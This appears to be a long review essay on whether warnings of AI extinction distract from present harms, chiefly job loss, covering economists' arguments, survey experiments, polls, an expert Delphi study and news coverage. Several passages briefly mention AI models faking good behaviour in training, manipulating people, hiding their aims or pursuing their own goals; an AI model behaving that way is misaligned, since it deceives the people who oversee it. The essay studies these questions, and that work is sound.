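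Acemoglu's better argument is about power. He makes it with a thought experiment in a syndicated column, the Oman Observer's *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024). Suppose that an AI able to outperform humans at most mental tasks arrives in 2040, and that until then every AI system does only what people direct it to do. In 2039, a company he calls Corporation X controls a system almost that capable. Even if safety researchers have ensured that the system serves its owner's aims, Corporation X can use it to enslave people. If it only enriches its shareholders, inequality may still grow until democracy stops working. Acemoglu thinks a second company with a similar system would not help, because competition could make both more ruthless. He concludes that we need much stronger institutions to restrain technology companies, and that talk of superintelligence obscures this need while helping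 the industry attract talent and money.

The thought experiment shows that obedient AI would not be enough to keep people safe. Obedience would still matter, because a disobedient system could ruin even a well-regulated company's plans. The thought experiment also assumes that systems never act for themselves before a specific date, but they may well start to do so gradually.

In a later paper, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) asked what companies could build instead. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Two of their three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance would both get aircraft repaired but would affect mechanics differently. One guides an untrained person through each repair, so an airline no longer needs certified mechanics. The other takes a trained mechanic's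 photographs and field notes, suggests tests and offers practice cases, which makes the mechanic's training more valuable.

They argue that companies underinvest in the second kind, partly because of who gets the profit. Suppose a firm produces $100 million of value, of which skilled workers receive $60 million and owners $40 million. A machine that makes those workers replaceable cuts output to $95 million but leaves the owners with $50 million. The owners will buy it, even though it makes the firm less productive. They also blame an "ideological vision" in computer science whose highest goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human abilities. A company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to build a better assistant for electricians.

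That last point is the closest the economists come to explaining how talk of superintelligence could harm workers without anyone deliberately neglecting them. It is more an objection to the goal of building AGI than to the warnings, though, since people who promise AGI share that goal with people who fear it. Some who fear AGI also want to stop its pursuit. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence would steer companies away from the goal Acemoglu objects to, which may help explain why he signed the proposal. The economists acknowledge that they have only anecdotal evidence about where the money goes.

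They propose nine policies based on their analysis. The US government could use its buying power in health care, where public insurers pay 43 per cent of the bills, to reward tools that let nurses do more. It could also rebalance the tax code, enforce competition law, give workers more say and discourage "expertise theft". These policies need officials who understand AI, and they say the United States lacks them. Testing models for dangerous abilities could compete for the same experts, because the people who could judge a nursing tool are often the people an agency would hire to do that testing.

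The economist Joshua Gans shares Acemoglu and colleagues' wish for more equal outcomes but doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is. One of their own examples supports his doubt. The US patent office uses AI to find earlier inventions that resemble a new one. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker if examiners use the time saved for deeper comparisons, but say it may simply save labour if examiners only work faster. Because the software is the same in both cases, a legislature would have trouble writing a rule to favour pro-worker AI even if it gave the subject its full attention.

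### A definition of safety without wages

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument about jobs. Hazra and colleagues observe that safety researchers study how users get round a model's restrictions, how models manipulate people or fake good behaviour during training, and whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but pay much less attention to how AI affects society over years. They think the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of "human agency and economic dignity" at work.

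The paper describes six risks. Its clearest evidence comes from online freelance markets, where posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent relative to posts for manual work after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared. Freelance markets react faster than ordinary employment, so these figures are a poor guide to the whole economy. The paper also argues that automation may advance faster than people can retrain and that it favours owners over workers. If a machine supplies a skill cheaply, the skill's price falls for everyone who sells it, while investors lose nothing. The paper also raises concerns about poorer countries that consume AI without building it, students who lean on chatbots and then do worse alone, and artists whose work trains their replacements.

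The first risk the paper lists, technical debt, is the least convincing. In software, the term means taking a shortcut now that creates more work later. The paper extends it to a whole economy, arguing that people borrow when young and save in middle age because they expect a steady career, and that if AI makes incomes unpredictable they will save more out of caution and plan less. That is plausible, but it follows from insecure work generally, and calling it a debt created by rushed AI models adds little.

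The authors do not want to slow AI down, because they expect development would then move elsewhere. They ask governments to expand unemployment insurance, strengthen the safety net and pay for retraining, and they ask researchers to consider displacement when designing systems. They want developers to publish their data and models so that a few large companies don't control the technology. They also want the law to require companies to watermark AI-generated content, since no company will do it alone if customers might prefer a rival's unmarked output.

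For writers and artists, they propose disclosure of training data and royalties, preferably based on the Shapley value. AI companies now have a reason not to ask permission, because bargaining with millions of copyright owners may cost more than losing a lawsuit. When one publisher did make a deal, authors were offered a single non-negotiable payment of $2,500. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory that pays each contributor the average of what they add, over every order in which contributors could join. Suppose a model trained on one novelist's books would earn $60, on another's $40, and on both $80, because the books overlap. The first novelist adds $60 if she comes first and $40 if she comes second, so she receives $50. The second adds $40 or $20 and receives $30, which brings the total to $80. Nobody could train a model on every combination of a million authors, so a real scheme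 would have to estimate these amounts.

Hazra and colleagues say OpenAI, Anthropic and Google engage in a form of regulatory capture when they shape AI policy. They propose countering this with more lobbying by others, and point to the Writers Guild of America, which bargained over AI in scriptwriting, and to a campaign to unionise technology and video game workers. They also want sympathetic AI developers to lobby, which is slightly at odds with their warning about capture.

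The paper shows that safety research mostly leaves out AI's effects on work, but not that fear of catastrophe is the cause. A hospital's infection team doesn't study nurses' pay, but that doesn't mean infections distract from pay, since other people negotiate it. Labour economists have likewise studied automation for decades outside the field of AI safety. The omission does matter if a government treats "AI safety" as the whole of its AI policy, because then no one in that government is working on jobs. The paper's recommendations on insurance and retraining make more sense as advice to such a government than to a laboratory's safety team, which would lack the expertise to design unemployment benefits.

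### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues put the critics' argument in a form that readers can check. Simplified, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - hype and investment in AI increase;
   - technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
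   - political leaders aim their bills at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the warnings has to reject one of them. Swoboda and colleagues dispute both.

They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that the warnings caused the growth and consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation. They add that investment could pay for work on both present and future harms. This objection succeeds, but it does little to weaken the argument that the warnings are a distraction. More investment might well lead to more automation and lost jobs, but increasing a present harm is different from distracting people from it.

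To the complaint that the warnings give executives prominence, defenders reply that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement. That is a weak answer, because signing didn't give professors the access to the White House that company heads had that summer. Their better reply is that executives have long dominated policy discussions about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down, so AI executives probably owe their prominence to money and position rather than to what they say about extinction.

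As evidence that companies care about present harms, Swoboda and colleagues cite Google, which withdrew its Gemini image generator in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. But Google was fixing a fault that embarrassed it in front of customers. A translator who loses her clients can't put similar pressure on the company whose product replaced her, so the company's concern for its brand does not protect her. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. But a company could silence its staff about specific faults while its chief executive talks freely about distant risks.

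People who reject the distraction argument cite political leaders' attention to present harms. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order addressed bias, fraud and job displacement. The California case shows that legislators can deal with both kinds of danger in a single session. However, a vetoed bill still takes up hearings and staff time, and the deepfake bills did not address layoffs. Of all the examples they give of attention to present harms, only the executive order concerns work.

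They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always fixed. They report the writer Grunewald's findings that Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread, and that AI ethics organisations kept their funding. They concede that there could be some distraction. For instance, a laboratory worried about bias might spend its time cleaning its training data, which someone worried about an AI takeover might think useless. They also concede that companies could distract the public by talking only about future systems while explicitly playing down current harms.

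The paper's objections defeat the version of the argument that it reconstructs, and they show that critics had asserted the main causal claims without testing them. But that version is mostly about companies and politicians, and it requires all four effects together. A critic can drop three of them and argue only that committees have too little time. The paper also doesn't consider whether the word "safety" itself leaves out wages. Its objections are much weaker against the argument that Hazra and colleagues make.

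### How one concern could support the other

A common reply to the distraction claim is that work on AI's present harms and work on catastrophic risk help each other. Scott Alexander gives an example in Astral Codex Ten. Research into how AI systems reach their decisions can show why a program recommends parole for one prisoner and not another, and later researchers could use the same methods to see whether an advanced system is hiding its aims. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, similarly reply that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Alexander admits, with some embarrassment, that he tends to dismiss research on narrow AI's harms, so the sympathy between the camps has limits.

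For biased decisions the reply is strong, because one tool serves both purposes. It is weaker for jobs, because unemployment insurance and tests for dangerous abilities each address only one of the two problems. The connection between jobs and catastrophe is political. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, argue that present harms can make every other threat harder to handle, for example when algorithms addict people to their devices and so worsen a mental health crisis. Acemoglu said in Fortune (2026) that American democracy would not survive a path of destroying jobs and widening inequality. A country whose democracy was failing would also struggle to enforce a difficult rule against a powerful AI company.

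Hazra and colleagues go further and treat job displacement as a possible catastrophe in itself. They use the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, and accumulative risks, in which damage to economies and institutions builds up until they collapse. They also cite an argument that people influence society partly because it needs their work, so replacing that work would weaken human control even if no AI rebelled. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that liberal democracy could not survive if 50 to 70 per cent of people became jobless and hopeless.

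If that is right, a warning about jobs can also be a warning about catastrophic risk, so the two don't always compete for attention. But a loss has to be permanent to count as existential, and Hazra and colleagues themselves draw a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which destabilised societies that later recovered and grew richer. Also, if every serious harm counts as catastrophic because it might lead to disaster, nobody can test whether attention to catastrophe displaces attention to other harms.

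Price defends attention to extinction on other grounds. His principle, "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. For a risk to the whole species, he suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. He thinks *Nature*'s editors were reckless to dismiss the risk from AI, because they could not have known it was below that level. He accepts that the principle could forbid almost anything if the imagined disaster were big enough, but replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

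Price's principle is a good answer to someone who wants to stop discussing extinction. It's less helpful to a committee chair with twenty days to allocate, and taken literally it could produce the neglect of present harms that critics fear. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and no forecast of layoffs will outweigh that. Price does not draw this conclusion. He grants that time and money are finite and recommends that people concerned with both kinds of risk work together. The chair would do better to consider what one more day on each subject would add. After fifteen days on pathogens, a sixteenth will probably teach the members less than a first day on layoffs.

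Some people now give both kinds of warning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed in July 2026. The statement warns of "large-scale job displacement", according to Global News' *‘We must act now’ on AI’s economic impacts, says economists*. Acemoglu signed it. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of its organisers, and Yoshua Bengio, another signer, had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. For those two, at least, fear of extinction did not crowd out concern about work. But the new statement calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" without specifying any, so a legislature would still have to find time to choose them.

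### Distracted voters and distracted committees

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the public and its institutions as one audience. A person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, and bad news about AI in one respect may make people more suspicious of it in others. In survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, warnings of catastrophe did not reduce readers' concern about immediate harms. Experience with AI may also matter more than headlines. In a 2024 survey that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, 42 per cent of workers who used AI on the job expected it to reduce their opportunities, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not.

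Committees and foundations have to choose which issues to take up. A Senate committee may schedule a hearing on pathogens instead of layoffs because a chief executive has agreed to appear, even if every senator cares about layoffs as much as before. Opinion polls and Google search data cannot detect this. Institutions can also neglect jobs without being distracted. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the philosopher David Thorstad thinks that political leaders use existential risk to cover their failure to deal with present problems. If so, without the warnings they might have found another excuse and done no more for workers.

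Voters' concern can also limit how long a legislature neglects a subject. Lichtenberg reported before the 2026 midterm elections that anxiety about AI had become a major campaign issue, and a member of Congress who ignores lost jobs must face those voters within two years. Foundations and research institutes don't answer to voters, so a narrow definition of safety could last much longer there.

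## Survey experiments and polls on public concern

Researchers can test part of the distraction claim by showing one group of ordinary people warnings of extinction, showing another group nothing, and seeing whether the first group cares less about lost jobs and other present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments in 2024 and published the results in *PNAS* in April 2025. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concluded from their study that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but the study tested only part of that claim and supports a narrower conclusion.

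### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Before each study, they registered their hypotheses, 69 in total, so that they could not choose one afterwards to suit the data.

One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about harms AI causes now, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

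Participants then rated statements about catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi measured what they call capability by asking how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, the problem described. They came to think that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately about likelihood (whether it would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did), and in Study 3 they asked about all three.

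The table shows the effects of reading the extinction headlines. A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one measured if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would pass that threshold by chance, on average, so Hoes and Gilardi also report p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

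| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
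| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are also positive, though only the one from Study 1 remains statistically significant after the adjustment. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

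In Study 3, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, although a catastrophe that threatens humanity should score far higher than a biased hiring decision. This suggests that many participants used the impact scale loosely.

### The drop in Study 2

The exception in the table complicates the claim that the study refutes the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The p-value was below 0.005 before adjustment and 0.051 after, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

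A critic of the warnings could explain this as a contrast effect, in which losing a job looks like a smaller matter next to the end of humanity. The same readers rated present harms as more likely, by 0.36 points, though that result was much weaker. Suppose a reader would have rated job losses 6 for likelihood and 7 for impact without the warnings. With both changes, her ratings become 6.36 and 6.58. Their product, a crude measure of expected harm, is 42 before and just under 42 after. By that measure her concern barely changes, but a politician who looks only at how serious people think a problem is would see a drop.

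Study 3 did not replicate the drop, and its estimate was slightly positive. The two results differ by more than chance would easily explain, so a difference in design may have contributed. Half of Study 2's participants were British and all of Study 3's were American, so an effect confined to Britain could not have appeared in Study 3. Participants in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Everyone in Study 3, including the control group, therefore had to think about several catastrophes while answering, which could have narrowed the difference between the groups. Neither explanation has been tested separately, and the Study 2 result could still be a fluke.

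Hoes and Gilardi's title says that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms, but in the results section they report only that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction. Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none, since a small study will often miss a real effect. To show that an effect is absent or negligible, researchers have to decide how large a drop in concern about immediate harms would matter, and then show that their data rule out a drop of that size.

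The published estimates and unadjusted p-values give rough plausible ranges for Study 3's effects. The effect on the impact of present harms ranges from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The range for likelihood is similar, and for capability, on the ten-point scale, it is from a fall of 0.1 to a rise of 0.4. Study 3 therefore makes it unlikely that the headlines reduced concern by more than about a fifth of a point on any of the three measures. This is good evidence against a large distraction effect among American readers, but it can't exclude a tiny one, which might still matter if people saw such headlines every week for years.

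### Beyond five headlines

Participants read five headlines once and then answered questions. People who follow the news have seen warnings of catastrophe on and off since 2023, often from famous people, and the experiments do not measure the effect of that repeated exposure. It may be larger, because the message builds up, or smaller, because people get used to it. Hoes and Gilardi also ran all three studies in the first half of 2024, well before the most prominent warnings from the companies.

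Their samples balanced ideology and gender, but people who sign up to answer online surveys for money probably know more about AI than the average voter. The control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper editor usually chooses between an extinction story and another story. If an extinction story replaces one about layoffs, readers lose whatever the layoffs story would have taught them, and the experiment doesn't measure that loss.

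The ratings also let participants give every danger a nine, whereas a voter making one call to a member of Congress has to choose a subject. Hoes and Gilardi did measure some things closer to action. Participants could support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, rank the risks against each other, and, in Study 2, say whether they supported policies on AI. But the article's main text reports only the three ratings, so its main finding is about people's opinions of harms and doesn't show whether warnings change support for acting on them.

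Hoes described the finding modestly in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but regards the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

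### Which messages move people to act

In a later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to take a step such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

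The study used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. A person therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different messages. Unlike ratings, this method forces people to choose, so it comes closer to the situation of a voter with limited time.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall and last or second-last for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of inequality and mental health. This complicates the result for existential risk, because a warning that AI could help someone build such a weapon is also a warning of mass death. People seem to respond more to whether they can picture a disaster than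 to its size.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The researchers did not test these explanations against each other. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risks, and all four want people to demand rules that would reduce those risks, including extinction. They recommend talking about jobs and children to build support for regulating AI generally.

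That advice reverses the distraction claim. People who fear extinction propose to spend their campaign money on warnings about employment because those warnings work better. A labour advocate could welcome the publicity but still worry that a law campaigners win by talking about jobs might do nothing for people who lose their jobs.

The method measures only the messages' relative appeal. A message can rank last and still persuade some people. The study had no control group that saw no messages, so it can't show whether any of the 18 would have produced more petition signatures. People also tend to say they would do more than they actually do.

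In the same project's focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat of losing them to politics. Many thought they were responsible for retraining or protecting their own position. This gives a rival explanation for weak political pressure over lost jobs, because workers who blame themselves for not learning new software have little reason to demand action from a legislature, whether or not they have heard warnings of extinction.

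Other experiments suggest that adding detail to a warning changes little. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans about 16 possible worries, from deepfakes to suffering in AI systems. About half saw a one-sentence definition of each worry, and the other half saw a longer description with examples. Travis M. found in *Study Report* that the longer descriptions raised concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, too little to distinguish from chance. Because everyone read about all 16 worries, the experiment cannot show whether stressing one would have reduced concern about another.

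*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 before and after they heard the arguments. The survey covered how large people thought the risk was, how confident they were, and how much priority they thought society should give to reducing it. The audience chose to attend, so their views may not represent the public's. The survey also covered only extinction, so it cannot show how the arguments affected concern about work.

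The link between fear and support for policy is clearer in surveys than in experiments. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more likely to want it regulated, and so are people who know more about it. Political ideology made no difference. People preferred international rules to national ones only modestly for AI in the workplace and policing, but more strongly for military AI. The link between perceived risk and support for regulation is a correlation, so warnings may not have caused the support. Perhaps people who like regulation are also more likely to call a technology risky.

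### How voters rank jobs and extinction

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported that 71 per cent of adults in June 2026 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expected more. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70 per cent expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reported that 56 per cent of voters in a Fox News poll published in April said AI hurts job creation in the United States, while 21 per cent said it helps.

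A poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, held between 29 May and 3 June 2026, found that 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. But just 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters both expected extinction and left AI off that list, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain and colleagues (2026) thought that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because a person can care about AI and still put the price of food and a parent's medical bills first.

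The same poll found a similar pattern for jobs. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain and colleagues describe as the two most exposed to AI already. The poll also found support for guaranteed jobs or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) if the feared damage arrives. One of Jain's colleagues warned that people have not thought through what such a policy would involve, and that their answers may depend on whether the payment is $15,000 or $50,000.

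Fewer people are also concerned about AI taking jobs when they are asked about their own. Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026) reported that 23 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI taking their own job in 2026. About 28 per cent of the sample did not work, so the figure among workers was nearer a third. The Clearer Thinking survey found the same gap for AI's effects generally, with 43 per cent of people more concerned about society than about their own lives and only 2.4 per cent more concerned about themselves.

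These figures cannot all be ranked together, because some questions measure what people expect, some what concerns them and some what they consider a top issue. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, about 60 per cent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and in the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries in June 2025, 57 per cent were concerned about jobs. By that measure, the two worries are about equally common. The ranking is clearer when a single survey covers both. Jobs did much better than extinction in the message test, and in the Clearer Thinking survey job loss ranked fourth of 16 worries and superintelligence thirteenth.

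Job loss was not the public's main worry about AI in either the Clearer Thinking survey or a Politico poll. The top three worries in the Clearer Thinking survey were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Many of those in the middle of the list were too close together for their exact order to mean much, though suffering in AI systems clearly came last. In the Politico poll, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 21 per cent of people were most concerned about job loss, compared with 29 per cent about higher electricity costs, which people connect with data centres, and 24 per cent about blackouts.

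AI as a whole ranks below older problems in public concern. A Fox News (2026) poll in March found 66 per cent of voters extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 86 per cent for inflation, 81 per cent for healthcare and 73 per cent for unemployment. In the five-country survey, people who named important problems without prompting put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. So if job losses compete with another issue for voters' attention, that issue is more likely to be the cost of living than extinction.

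Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public gives an issue little priority, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions. If few voters choose a candidate because of AI, officials have considerable freedom to choose which of its dangers to work on, and a warning could influence them without changing public opinion. This limits what any opinion experiment can show about whether warnings distract from economic policy.

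Pew's figure rose from 64 to 71 per cent while the warnings were spreading, the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were a distraction. But AI also became much more capable during those two years, and more people used it at work. Without the warnings, the figure might have risen by more or by less. The Pew, Fox and Argument polls also predate September 2026, when the warnings became most prominent.

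### Worries that rise together

In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried more about one danger of AI tended to worry more about the others. The opposite might be expected if fear of superintelligence drove out concern about jobs. All 120 possible pairs among the survey's 16 worries were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying tendencies that could explain many answers, found one dominant factor that accounted for about half of the variation. Travis M. interprets this factor as a person's overall level of concern about AI.

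Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis and found that existential and immediate risks formed separate factors. The two findings are compatible because separate factors can still be correlated, as height and weight are. Most items in the Clearer Thinking list also concern present or near-term harms, so a single factor was more likely to dominate there.

The correlation could have an explanation that has little to do with AI. Some people worry about most things, and some give high ratings on every questionnaire. That would produce positive correlations even if a particular warning made the person who heard it less concerned about jobs. An anxious person might rate their worry about jobs at 8 and extinction at 7, then drop to 7 on jobs after reading an alarming essay, and still score above most people on both. An experiment is needed to detect that drop, and the Hoes and Gilardi experiments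 mostly found small rises.

The correlations are better evidence about politics. They show that people who fear extinction are largely the same people who fear for their jobs, so a campaign on one subject can recruit people who already worry about the other. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination caused by AI, but political views did not predict overall concern or concern about job loss.

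### Where experts place economic risks

Expert opinion is another way to judge whether warnings of catastrophe take attention from more urgent problems. Earlier surveys mostly asked experts about AI as a single danger. Hoes and Gilardi, for instance, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. We cannot tell from that estimate whether the researcher would put additional money into safety tests or unemployment insurance.

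*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, mentions staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors, and risk specialists from financial firms.

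For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that both take practical, cost-effective precautions.

The experts rated five risks as most severe if no new precautions are taken: dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. The five average scores were nearly tied, ranging from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. Inequality and unemployment was not among the five, but the study's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is close to the concern Acemoglu raises about Corporation X. The experts gave power centralisation an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. When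 they chose up to three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 per cent named power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

The study's choice of categories affects these positions. It splits economic harm into at least three categories: power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and the devaluation of human effort. An expert who mainly fears that AI will leave workers poor and powerless could reasonably have chosen any of these, so that fear may look less common than it is.

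The study's definition of "catastrophic" is also broader than in most warnings. It covers more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy. If two million workers each lost $50,000 in pay, they would lose $100 billion in total. Human extinction and wage losses on that scale can therefore fall in the same top category, so the study doesn't show which of them experts fear more. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that the scale suits sudden disasters better than gradual social change, which would lower the ratings of economic risks.

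Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Sixty-six rated inequality and unemployment, and 120 rated dangerous capabilities, so the two scores come from partly different people. Each group was probably inclined to take its own subject seriously. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say the bank had no influence on the analysis.

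The second scenario, in which governments and companies take practical precautions, is the most useful for policy on jobs. The experts estimated that these precautions would cut the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points, to 12 per cent, and from AI systems that pursue their own goals by 8 points, to 9 per cent. Inequality and unemployment still had an 11 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, one of only five risks above 10 per cent after precautions. On the study's broad definition of catastrophe, the experts therefore see one through lost work and inequality as about as likely as one through a misaligned AI. Saeri and colleagues say the economic risks persist because of market structure and who receives the gains, which a developer's safety team cannot change. They see competition policy and labour protections as the remedy.

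## Studies of news coverage and company statements

Most people hear warnings of AI catastrophe through the news, and companies use the same stories to argue for the rules they want. Researchers have counted companies' arguments, the people reporters quote and the dangers that get attention, but several of these counts leave out jobs.

### What companies argue when they want lighter rules

If companies relied on warnings of catastrophe to shape regulation, the warnings should appear in their arguments about it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, examined such arguments in 100 news articles about AI policy. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss cases, and the team listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, meaning ways companies bend rules or public debate in their favour. These include lobbying, private meetings, ignoring existing law, funding research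 and hyping technology. Two team members then read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they found. Reuters published 75 of the articles, and the other 25 came from a pool the experts had collected. The team counted 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

In 49 articles the team also found arguments that made capture sound reasonable, and sorted them into 11 recurring narratives, none of which was a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. The most common narrative, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 per cent of all the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 per cent. Appeals to the national interest came third, usually expressed as a fear of falling behind in a race, and appeals to competitiveness came fourth, at 12 per cent. Rarer narratives were that lawmakers misunderstand the technology, that rules should wait until it matures,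 or that companies can regulate themselves.

None of the 75 Reuters articles sampled used a warning of catastrophe to justify lighter rules, which fits poorly with the claim that companies use fear to get the rules they want. The sample is unlikely to have missed a common argument by chance, because if one in twenty such articles had made this one, a random sample of 75 would miss all of them only about 2 per cent of the time. The articles instead contain arguments that AI is valuable and that rules will slow it down. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* gives a similar list of beliefs that obstruct the campaigners it supports, including that regulation stifles innovation and that AI is inevitable progress. The fund also supports Birhane's laboratory, so the two lists are not fully independent.

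The method could have missed warnings of catastrophe, though, because the team recorded only narratives that justified capture. A chief executive who tells a senator that AI might kill everyone and asks for a licensing law is not arguing for lighter rules, so an annotator would have had little reason to record the warning as a narrative. The annotator might instead have recorded it as a mechanism, perhaps "hyping technologies", which the team defines as promoting AI's abilities without evidence, or "ethics washing", which includes posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action. Some of the 249 instances could therefore be such warnings. An executive's claim that AI is so dangerous that America must build it first would probably count under national interest.

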